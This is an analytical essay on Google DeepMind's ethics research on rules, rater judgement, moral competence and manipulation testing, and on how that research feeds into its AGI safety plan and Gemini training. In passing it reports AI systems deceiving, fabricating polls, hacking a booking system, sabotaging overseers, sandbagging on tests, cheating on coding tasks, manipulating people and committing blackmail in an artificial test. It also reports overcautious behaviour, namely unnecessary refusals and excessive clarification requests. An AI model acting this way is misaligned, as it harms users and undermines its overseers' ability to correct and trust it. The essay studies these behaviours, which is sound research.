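Participation can become a token exercise if the participants' influence ends when the session does. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue that as participation becomes fashionable, researchers need to consider who should benefit most from it. Isaac, Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed co-wrote both that paper and STELA, which warns that developers can use communities to improve products that mainly benefit the developers. STELA also says its own process was not "fully participatory". Participants received $150 each, but they did not talk to the chatbot or propose rules, and the researchers chose what participants saw. Bergman and colleagues did not report training a model on the 38 rules, and they left open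 whether rules from communities reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

They also left open what to do when rules conflict. Outside experts who reviewed the whole set found some tension with legal standards and human rights, and Bergman and colleagues think developers may sometimes have to defer to experts over participants. Even rules without such problems would conflict in some cases, and a rater would then have to choose between them.

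### When two rules conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* includes an example from a set of human judgements that Anthropic released for training models to be harmless. A user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the right choice. One reply offers to explain how belief in God can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade them. The principle "Be helpful" favours the second reply because it addresses what the user wants to discuss, while "Balance both sides" favours the first.

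The rater chose the reply about belief in God. Perhaps the rater thought that the user should understand the friend before trying to change the friend's mind. Perhaps the rater was religious, or just thought the other reply was too short. The dataset doesn't record the reason, so the reward model is trained on the choice alone. Suppose seven out of ten raters would make the same choice. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the reply about belief in God higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. After reinforcement learning, the chatbot may give this kind of reply far more often than seven times in ten. It would then look like a rule to users, even though three in ten raters preferred the other reply.

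The full wording of the principle about balance applies it to "controversial political issues", and whether a friend's faith is a political issue is open to interpretation. Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a longer list of rules would not remove the need to interpret them. If a developer added a more precise rule, such as "stay neutral about religion unless the user asks for arguments", raters would still have to decide whether asking how to convince a friend counts as asking for arguments.

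*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* examined Anthropic's data and a second public dataset, using 21 principles from Anthropic's work on public input. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which of two replies each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same reply, or no principle favoured either one. Even when the principles agreed, raters chose the other reply 29 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data and about 14 per cent of the time in the other dataset.

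The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had not worked from these 21 principles, and some may have had good reasons that the list doesn't cover. They were also disagreeing with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, and other interpretations are possible. But the figures suggest that a developer who publishes a list of principles has told the public only part of what the model will learn.

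A chatbot may also fail to learn raters' preferences even when its reward model has learned them. The paper measured how strongly raters favoured each principle in conflicts, then did the same for two small models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked the principles much as the raters did, reversing only 14 and 21 per cent of pairs. The chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 71 and 44 per cent, slightly more than before this training (69 and 39 per cent). Larger models might do better. Still, a developer who checks only the reward model could wrongly believe that the chatbot has learned the raters' priorities.

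Raters can make their discretion easier to review by writing down their reasons. Bell and colleagues describe a case in which a user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies politely asked what this meant. The rater preferred the longer one. From that choice alone, someone might have inferred the principle "give more detail", but the rater had written that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such explanations into general principles. The explanations take more work to collect, and people may not always know why they chose as they did, but developers can examine and challenge the reasons given.

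### Do good answers show good judgement?

If rules leave so much open, a model that follows them needs something like judgement. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test for this. They argue that current tests do not prove moral competence, and they set out a roadmap for tests that would, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May is a researcher.

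A model can give a good answer for a bad reason. For example, it may repeat the usual verdict on a famous dilemma because its training data included hundreds of discussions of it. This does little harm if the same questions come up again, but Haas and colleagues have in mind uses such as allocating organs for transplant, where a hospital cannot test every case in advance. They think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well reliably and at scale. It would also give the public grounds for trust by showing how and why the model responds as it does.

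One way to test a model's competence is to change a case and see whether its answer changes when it should, and only then. Suppose a model recommends which of two patients should receive a kidney. It should change its answer if told that the kidney is a poor match for the patient it chose, but not if someone relabels the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models often changed their moral judgements when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

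Moral competence also includes noticing which details matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models beat ordinary people on the ready-made dilemmas most tests use, in which nearly every detail is morally relevant. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people, a weakness most tests would have missed. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the subject and found that researchers paid too much attention to whether a model reached the accepted verdict and too little to the quality of its reasoning.

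These experiments used models that are now old, and some people think the worry is out of date. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* invites readers to give a current model any moral problem, and predicts that its answer will be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. This fairly challenges the comparison with a memorising student, because a model can't have memorised answers to problems that readers have just made up. But a reader who poses a moral problem has already told the model that there is one. An agent that spends hours booking travel or sorting medical records has to notice the problem without help, which is closer to what Kilov and colleagues tested.

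Tests also have to let the model write its own replies. In many datasets, the model has to pick the better of two fixed replies, but a chatbot asked the question about atheism could also offer arguments, suggest a respectful conversation or refuse. Razeghi shows that the possible error depends on how far the model's own replies differ from those in the test. If the model gives 10 per cent of its answers in a form that the test never includes, and otherwise matches the test, its real failure rate could be up to ten percentage points higher than the measured one. Sparrow's testers avoided this problem by talking to Sparrow itself, but they were trying to make it fail, so their 8 per cent figure does not estimate its failure rate in ordinary use.

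Reasonable people disagree about how much a chatbot should help with the question about atheism, so there may be no single correct answer to test against. A tester can still ask the same chatbot how to convince an atheist friend to believe in God. If it offers tips for doing that but answers the original question with a case for faith, it isn't balancing both sides, whichever reply the tester prefers.

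## How does this work connect to Google DeepMind's AGI safety programme?

Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers work mainly on dangers that could cause severe harm, such as an AI system secretly sabotaging its developer's work. A chatbot could do this even if it handles moral questions well, and preventing sabotage would not ensure that the chatbot treats people fairly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan. It groups the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment of the AI system, mistakes by the system, and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

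In this plan, misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. "Knowingly" is meant broadly. A lending system that has learned to mark down applicants from a minority group counts as misaligned even if it can't report what it is doing, because the cause lies in the system or its training and its designers would not endorse the behaviour. If a chatbot jokes about death with a user at a funeral it hasn't been told about, that is only a mistake.

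The plan addresses intent alignment, since everything in it depends on what the developer intended or would endorse. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cover only "a specific subset" of what other researchers include under alignment.

The company's public descriptions are broader. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its alignment research as training models to act on "human values and societal goals". Dragan, Shah and colleagues announced the new plan in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), writing that AGI has to be "aligned with human values". In the next sentence, they defined misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from "human intentions". Their example is an AI system that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks the booking system to get seats other people have already taken. This goes against both human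 values and the user's intentions, so the example doesn't show the difference between them, as the case of the landlord who wants a letter with a false deadline would.

### Harm that the developer intends

One danger the plan describes is paternalism, which also worries the ethicists. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that helps to plan a city. It decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout, persuades the planners to agree, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the layout, but believes they would agree "if they knew better".

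This counts as misalignment because the developer wanted a city that people like. If the developer also sold the building materials for that layout and trained the system to promote the layout, residents would suffer the same deception. But the system would not be misaligned, because it would be doing what its developer intended. Misuse and mistakes, as Shah and colleagues define them, also involve harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends, so this scheme falls outside all four groups.

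Shah and colleagues say their groups are not exhaustive, so this is a gap in the plan rather than a contradiction. The four-party view of alignment is also most useful here, because on that view an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours its developer over society.

### What the plan leaves to others

Shah and colleagues cite the 2024 assistants report twice, each time for a structural risk. AI companions could distract people from real relationships, and society's values could become fixed if everyone relied on the same assistant for moral decisions. They then set structural risks aside in their plan because such risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone, and because deciding what would count as a solution "may require a broader political discussion".

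Gabriel would agree, but he treats the political discussion as part of alignment, while the safety plan begins after others have had that discussion. Shah and colleagues do argue, however, that techniques for aligning models to "arbitrary training targets" would help governments use loosely worded requirements to regulate models. If a parliament decided that assistants must respect teenagers' privacy, for example, developers would know how to train for it.

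The technical chapters also make limited use of the ethicists' work. Shah and colleagues cite the Sparrow paper as an example of training from human feedback. They also cite a 2024 paper by Manzini and colleagues when discussing how to keep human raters from relying too heavily on AI help.

### How manipulation became a safety concern

Citations are weak evidence of influence, but ethics and safety researchers have also worked together. In their August 2024 summary of the safety team's work, Shah and colleagues say the collaboration on the assistants report led to further work with the ethics and responsibility teams on persuasion and on justified trust in AI. The work on persuasion can be traced furthest into the company's safety rules.

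*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) examines how AI systems change people's minds and when this wrongs them. Its 20 authors included Keeling and Manzini, who co-led the assistants report; Tessler, who worked on the Habermas Machine; and Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt and Sophie Bridgers, who later helped write the safety plan. So ethicists and safety researchers developed the work together.

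El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their decisions. The same conversation can contain both, as when a fitness coach explains the health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

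This definition separates the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Persuading someone with good reasons can still lead to harm, as when someone persuades a parent to cook a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself, even if it leaves the person no worse off, because it fails to respect their ability to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues thought that existing safeguards focused too much on outcomes and too little on the process.

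The Frontier Safety Framework appeared a month after their paper. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in version 3. This level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

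The new level could have more than one origin. Its definition concerns the scale of the effect and does not mention bypassing people's reason, which was central to the work of El-Sayed and colleagues. Safety researchers also had their own interest in the subject. The 2025 plan lists persuasion as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and cites tests of persuasion that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. The EU's AI Act and a voluntary European code of practice from 2025 also cover harmful manipulation. The ethics research may have helped put manipulation into the framework, but its influence is clearer in how the company tests for manipulation.

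### Testing whether Gemini can manipulate people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for eight manipulative techniques. They took these techniques and their definition of manipulation from El-Sayed and colleagues. Akbulut and El-Sayed worked on both papers. Weidinger, who led the veil of ignorance experiments, is one of the last two names on the new study, and none of its 12 authors is among the 30 who wrote the safety plan. The test's origins in the ethics research are therefore much clearer than those of the framework's definition.

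The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each study concerned public policy, investment or health. In a policy study, for example, a participant first rated their support for letting police use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned each participant to one of three groups:

- The first group read cards that argued for one side.
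- The second talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side, and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- The third talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers had told it to use specific manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants rated their support again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment studies they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two food supplements. At the end, the researchers told participants that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

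Some participants began on the opposite side from the one that the cards or the model favoured. These are the shares of them who switched, worked out from the counts in the study:

| Topic | Read cards | Talked to the AI, with no instruction to manipulate | Talked to the AI, with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

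The model was much more persuasive than the cards on investment and moderately more persuasive on policy. It had a smaller effect on what people did with their money. About 60 per cent of those who talked to the model about investment staked some of an extra bonus on their chosen funds, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, 15 per cent gave up some of their bonus after talking to the model and 12 per cent after reading the cards, which was not a significant difference.

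These figures include honest persuasion, because they cover any change of mind, however it happened. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the investments better than cards could. To measure the process separately, they had another language model search the policy conversations for the eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming a group unfairly. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the model without those instructions.

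With these instructions, the model used manipulation in more than three times as many replies but won over hardly any more people on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because people noticed and resented them. Attempts to turn people against a group, or against their sources of information, were associated with more success. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. But if the pattern holds, a company that tested only whether a model changes minds could miss much of its manipulation, and one that only counted manipulative replies could misjudge the model's ability to change minds. El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process and outcome therefore made a practical difference to the test.

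### The judgement inside the measurement

Counting manipulative replies also requires someone to decide what manipulation is. For example, "Cameras that recognise your face will end privacy in public" could be an exaggerated appeal to fear or a fair summary of an argument. The language model that did the counting was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary raters' verdicts only 57 per cent of the time on a set of harder cases.

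Akbulut and colleagues also asked experts to label a few of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.05 with ordinary raters. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the first number is higher, but both are very low. Whether a borderline reply counts as manipulative therefore depends on whose idea of manipulation the developer adopts.

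Results also differed between countries on every measure. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A safety threshold based only on British and American volunteers could therefore be wrong for Indian users.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the model only on policy, investment and health, but they list companionship and romance among the settings that others might study. The assistants report had already raised concerns about both. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, the framework still classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. A developer that trains its own companion to keep users talking does not fit that category well, but the experiment could be adapted to test such a companion, since a hidden goal can come from a developer as well as from a criminal.

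### What the safety team reported in 2026

The company used the study's results in its safety decisions before the paper came out. Akbulut and colleagues say they expand on results in the Gemini 3 Pro framework report of November 2025, in which the company assessed the model for severe risks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), from the safety team, also list the manipulation study among the research behind that report and credit it to a "partner team".

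This is the best-documented link between the ethics research and the safety programme. In 2024, ethicists and safety researchers drew a distinction that shaped an experiment, which the company used to assess a model. Shah and Farquhar cite the Gemini 3 Pro report only as an example of the company's assessments, so it does not show that every later model went through the same test. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory" in March 2026.

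Shah and Farquhar's summary contains much less about choosing values. They mention research on using artificial documents to instil "positive principles" in models, but not who chooses the principles or how. They also leave out the ethics, responsibility and value-pluralism teams, which the 2024 summary mentioned.

This omission is weak evidence, because Shah and Farquhar were describing their own team's work and other teams may have been choosing the principles. But their interest in measurement may help explain the difference. They value "approximate quantitative measurements of thorny concepts" because a number lets people make decisions that would otherwise need an expert, and Akbulut and colleagues produced such measurements for manipulation.

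Manipulation could enter the safety rules as one more capability to measure, while the question of whose values a model should follow had no obvious place in them. The availability of numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments on voting and the veil of ignorance also produced plenty. Manipulation is also a danger that almost everyone wants less of, and a safety team can choose a threshold and add protections when a model crosses it. If a survey finds that 60 per cent of people want an assistant to help the worst-off first, the result doesn't provide a threshold. Someone still has to decide what the majority is entitled to and what the other 40 per cent are owed.

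### A division of labour, or the simple thesis?

A safety team has good reasons to leave that question to others. An AI system that sabotages its overseers or helps someone make a biological weapon is bad on almost any set of values, so researchers can work on preventing this while other people argue about privacy and religion. They also have reason to hurry, since Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems matching the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks will exist by 2030. And engineers at one company are poorly placed to settle society's disagreements. Shah and colleagues seem to accept this, because they leave it to society to decide how bad a harm must be to count as severe.

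A critic could answer that the programme relies on the simple thesis that the choice of values can be left until later. The phrase "arbitrary training targets" is close to that thesis, since it suggests that the same techniques will work for any target.

We can test this against the plan's approach to supervision. An advanced AI system may do work that people can't check unaided, so Shah and colleagues want other AI systems to help people check it. In their preferred method, debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides between them. Many of the experiments they review use comprehension questions about a text the judge has not read in full. These questions have known answers, so the experimenters can count how often the judge is right.

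Nobody has such an answer key for whether an assistant should keep a fifteen-year-old's loss of faith secret from her parents. A judge who cares most about parental authority and a judge who cares most about privacy could hear the same honest debate and reach opposite verdicts. The debate might correct their factual mistakes, such as a false belief about how often parents punish children for losing their faith, but the developer would still have to choose whose verdict to train on.

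A similar difficulty arises with raters' biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could model and correct for these biases, including people's tendency to favour answers that fit their own beliefs and worldview. A developer should correct for this tendency when the question is about chemistry, but when it is about religion, the rater's worldview may be what a fair process ought to represent. As with Gabriel's informed preferences, a developer therefore has to decide which disagreements are errors before correcting anything.

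Shah and colleagues' choice of targets also favours some values over others. They recommend training AI systems to keep users informed and to check with them before important and irreversible actions, partly because this makes the systems easier to supervise. Most people would probably welcome such rules, and the ethicists recommend something similar for assistants. But the rules give weight to individual control, so the target is not arbitrary, even though the plan leaves the choice of values to others.

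The division of labour still explains the plan as a whole better, because Shah and colleagues state which questions they leave out and why. The criticism applies where the two halves of the work have to meet. There, the plan needs a narrow version of the simple thesis to be true, because methods that researchers developed on questions with agreed answers must also work for principles that people chose after a long argument.

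Other documents could change this assessment. The division of labour would look much less sensible if nobody else at the company were responsible for deciding on values, or if the people responsible had no influence on training. It would also be misleading if safety researchers were choosing "positive principles" themselves. The charge that they rely on the simple thesis would be much weaker, however, if they had changed a technique because of a question about values, for example after testing debate with judges who held opposing moral views.

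Researchers could also test the thesis directly by training one copy of a model to produce the greatest total benefit and another never to violate certain rights. They could then put both under the same pressure and compare how reliably each follows its principle. If both did equally well, relying on the thesis would be fairly harmless, at least for those two principles. If the copy trained to respect rights followed its principle less reliably, the training method would favour one moral view before anyone had chosen between them.

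## Has this work shaped how Gemini is trained and tested?

Ethics research could change how Google tests Gemini or what Gemini learns in training. The public evidence of its influence is stronger for testing.

The best evidence would be a document showing that a team used a piece of research on a particular model, as Google DeepMind did when it drew on the harmful manipulation study to assess Gemini 3 Pro. Shared authors and citations are weaker evidence, because they show that the people who tested a model knew about the research, but not that it changed what they did. Company statements about human values are usually weaker still, because they rarely mention any research. If no document describes the research's influence, there may have been none, or the company may not have published the details.

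### Testing more than the model

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues divided sociotechnical evaluation into three layers. Suppose an assistant answers questions about which medicines are safe to take together:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's answers | How often does it say that a dangerous combination is safe? |
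| Human interaction | People using the assistant | Do patients believe a wrong answer, or do they check with a pharmacist? |
| Systemic impact | Institutions and society | Do more people end up in hospital after taking the wrong combination? |

The second layer can reverse the result of the first. Suppose model A gives a dangerous answer to 2 per cent of questions, and half the patients who receive one act on it. Model B gives a dangerous answer to 4 per cent, but it shows how uncertain each answer is, so only a tenth of the patients who receive a dangerous one act on it. Model A then causes 10 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 questions and model B causes 4, although model B looks twice as bad when evaluators test only the answers.

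Weidinger and colleagues suggested dividing this work according to who is best placed to do each part. A developer can test its own model, for example, but would need hospital records to study the third layer. The researchers also found that existing tests mostly examined models in isolation, and that few covered images, audio or video.

### How the company tested the first Gemini models

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind had tested Gemini. It argues that testing a model for bias and testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon require similar methods and institutions, so the researchers who do each should work together. Its co-authors include Gabriel and Isaac, along with Farquhar and Dafoe from the safety team. Shah and colleagues later listed the paper among the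 safety team's key work.

According to the paper, impact assessments and earlier research on the risks of large models informed the choice of what to test before Gemini's launch. The 2023 framework is one of six works it cites as examples of this research. This is better evidence than a general company statement, because it names the research and comes from people involved in the testing. But Weidinger was a lead author of both papers, and the claim does not identify any test that would have been missing without the framework.

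Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed early models that worked with images as well as text, and saw a need for better ways to measure bias in them. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed new ones. In one newer kind of test, researchers show the model a picture of a person and ask something that can't be known from the picture, such as the person's level of education. A model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues also compare the rules that Gemini Ultra had to follow, on subjects such as hate speech and child safety, to the rules for Sparrow.

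The paper distinguishes two uses of testing. Engineers use development evaluations during training to check how a model is doing and improve it. Assurance evaluations use prompts the engineers have not seen, and help the company decide whether to release the model. Keeping some prompts secret matters because a model can get better at a familiar test without getting safer.

Most of this testing was at the framework's first layer. The teams mainly used fixed tests, such as multiple-choice questions about bias, and automatic classifiers that imitated human raters. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they were extending their methods to experiments with people, because a false answer does harm only if somebody believes it. So the framework's main recommendation had little visible effect on the first Gemini tests. The clearest later example is the manipulation study, which ran experiments with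 people two years later but covers a single danger.

### Who attacks the model, and who judges the result

Developers also use red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Testers who choose their own attacks may keep returning to the obvious ones and miss others. *STAR* (2024), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, describes a method that gives each tester instructions generated from a template. The instructions tell the tester which rule to try to make the system break and which group to target, for example by provoking a stereotype about that group. With 6 rules and 20 groups, there would be 120 combinations, and 1,200 conversations could cover each one ten times.

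STAR also uses raters from the group under attack to judge whether the model has broken the rule. Weidinger and colleagues found that this made the judgements more sensitive. When raters disagree, another person considers their views before deciding. Majority voting can hide such disagreement. If two of ten raters belong to the group and both find a reply insulting, but the other eight don't, a majority vote records the reply as harmless.

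The method assumes that members of a group should have more say about insults to that group, a value judgement many people would accept. But members also disagree with one another, so someone still has to decide who is right. STELA had asked communities what the rules should be, and STAR asks them whether a model has followed the rules.

There seems to be no public statement that Google used STAR to test a Gemini release. Weidinger and colleagues write that the raters who attacked Gemini before its launch could adapt their strategy as a conversation went on. Sparrow's testers could do this too, so it does not show which method Google followed.

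Later Gemini documents include little about where their tests came from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports results from some of the safety tests the company ran during development, and refers readers to the earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its approach to testing. The earlier card explains that model cards provide "essential information" about a model, so they might well leave out the research behind a test even if that research was important.

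Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's approach to safety and security for one of its newest models. Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers severe misuse at length. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers how people might misuse the model, whether it has reached Google's capability thresholds, and whether it noticed it was being tested or deliberately performed badly. These questions come from the safety programme, and Google could answer all of them without considering whether an assistant favours its developer over its user.

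### Which stage of training matters most?

An ethicist who wanted to influence Gemini's behaviour would need to know which parts of training shape it. Google says in its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) that it uses both supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning to reduce risks. Research by its Language Model Interpretability team suggests that the example answers matter more than one might expect.

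In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned these models on Gemini's usual mixture of example answers and stopped there. They then compared them with the versions that Google had released, using four kinds of test:

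- On dilemmas about how an AI system should behave, they counted how often a model made the wrong choice, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test.
- On harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, they counted unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.
- On a programming task, they asked the model to make an algorithm run faster, and counted how often it cheated.
- On 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, they had automatic graders look for particular behaviours.

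The two sets of models behaved very similarly, which surprised the team. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety properties came from the first stage of training and the example answers, not from reinforcement learning. They do not claim that this applies to other companies' models or that it will stay true of Gemini. Reinforcement learning could also have an indirect effect, because some of the example answers are written by models, and an earlier model's answers could pass on behaviors it learned through reinforcement learning.

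If example answers matter more than reinforcement learning, the people who write or select them may do more to answer the normative question in practice than the people who later compare Gemini's replies. For example, they may have more influence over whether Gemini keeps a fifteen-year-old's secret.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found that trying to delete every training example that breaks a principle often works surprisingly badly. It considers seven possible explanations and examines three traits that fine-tuned Gemini models had and other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly artificial test. So even if the public agreed on a rule against blackmail and the company removed blackmail from its examples, the model might still blackmail someone.

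### Teaching Gemini positive traits

The team had more success with adding good examples. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the procedure:

1. The researchers started with a document that listed the traits they wanted.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented situations in which each trait would matter, and turned them into requests from users.
3. It answered each request with a description of the trait in its instructions, then revised the answer to fit the trait more closely without showing off.
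4. An automatic grader removed unrealistic or poor answers, and another filter removed near-duplicates.
5. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the requests and answers, but left out the instructions that had produced them.

In some versions, researchers first trained the model on invented blog posts, emails, Reddit threads and research papers about a world where Gemini already had these traits.

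Each example conversation contained one request for difficult advice and one answer, so the researchers chose tests that looked very different. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions and kept pressing it to agree with them. In another, it could reach its objective only by breaking a rule. In a third, it had access to emails and faced a threat to its autonomy, to test whether it would do something like leak information. In the last, another model tried for five turns to make it violate a trait, changing tactics as the conversation went on.

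Fine-tuning on the examples improved results on every test, though some gains were small. The invented documents helped on most tests, but it took the team many weeks to get any benefit from them. General ability hardly changed in the final versions.

The researchers wanted to teach the model "appropriate agency", so they included examples in which it asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example was sensible, but there were too many of them, and the model began asking for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?". A model can therefore learn the wrong behavior even when the principle and each example of it are sound.

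Early versions trained on the invented documents could also describe the traits without reliably acting on them, so a developer who asked such a model about its values would have got encouraging answers. This is another reason to test moral competence with unfamiliar situations.

The document that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off against one another and when not to follow them. The researchers suspect that this explanation helped, though they did not test it separately. If they are right, their result counts against the simple thesis. To write such a document, someone must first decide when honesty should give way to kindness, so engineers would get better technical results by settling more of the normative question beforehand.

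### Who chose the traits?

The researchers describe the traits as ones "we wanted the model to exhibit". They credit earlier technical work, including Anthropic's, for the method, but name no source for the traits. Most people would agree with some of them, for instance that a model should not change its mind just because the user disagrees. "Appropriate agency" is more contentious, because people disagree about how much an assistant should do without asking.

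The study was an experiment with a practical purpose, though it contains no mention of Google putting these traits into a released model. Shah and Farquhar explain that safety researchers used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The researchers now think today's models are similar enough to future ones for the work to carry over, and they collaborate with the Gemini teams to get their methods into production. This collaboration will make it harder for them to leave the choice of values to others.

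There is no public sign that the ethicists' work supplied any of Gemini's training principles. This is only weak evidence that Gabriel's six alignment targets had no influence, because they are categories and could have influenced an engineer's thinking without leaving a trace. It is stronger evidence against the use of STELA's rules or the Habermas Machine's statements, which are written texts. If Google had trained Gemini on either, it could easily have said so, and it would have had a good reason to, since public participation would make its choices look more legitimate. It is therefore more likely than not that Google did not use them directly, although a confidential document could show otherwise.

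Anthropic publishes the constitution on which it trains its Claude models, so outsiders can at least read the principles and argue about them.

Voices of All in Alignment, the 2024 team for value pluralism, was best placed to connect the two kinds of work, because it belonged to the same organisation as Gemini's safety trainers. But Shah and colleagues described the team without citing any of its publications, and it's unclear whether it has since closed, moved or changed its name. Google may use its techniques to train Gemini today, but no public document seems to confirm this.

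### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had already announced some changes to Google DeepMind on 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

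The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. Staff told managers they would lose independence and know less about what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to move to research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported fears that the team would become less able to detect threats.

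Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said its work would not change. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) reported King's assurances that the team would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing resources and its staff numbers, and that the company would still support publishing research. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

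Two years earlier, Google had moved staff in the opposite direction for a similar reason. In *Building for our AI future*, Google announced that responsible AI teams from its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness helped, moving staff further away probably has drawbacks.

How much harm the move does depends on the kind of test. Development evaluations require regular contact with engineers because they are meant to improve a model while it can still change. Assurance evaluations benefit from some distance, so moving the testers away from the model's developers could make them more independent. But global affairs is an odd place for independent testers, because its job includes persuading governments to trust Google, and a bad test result makes that harder. King's promise of access addresses the staff's worry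 about contact with engineers better than it addresses this conflict of interest.

It is unclear from published accounts whether the ethics researchers moved too. The 2024 job advertisement placed HEART, Gabriel's team, within the company's "responsibility research", so HEART could have been part of the group that moved. But journalists do not list moral philosophy or experiments on public deliberation among that group's duties, and Google has used "responsibility" for several different teams. If HEART did move, its members now work in a different part of Google from the researchers deciding which positive traits to teach Gemini.
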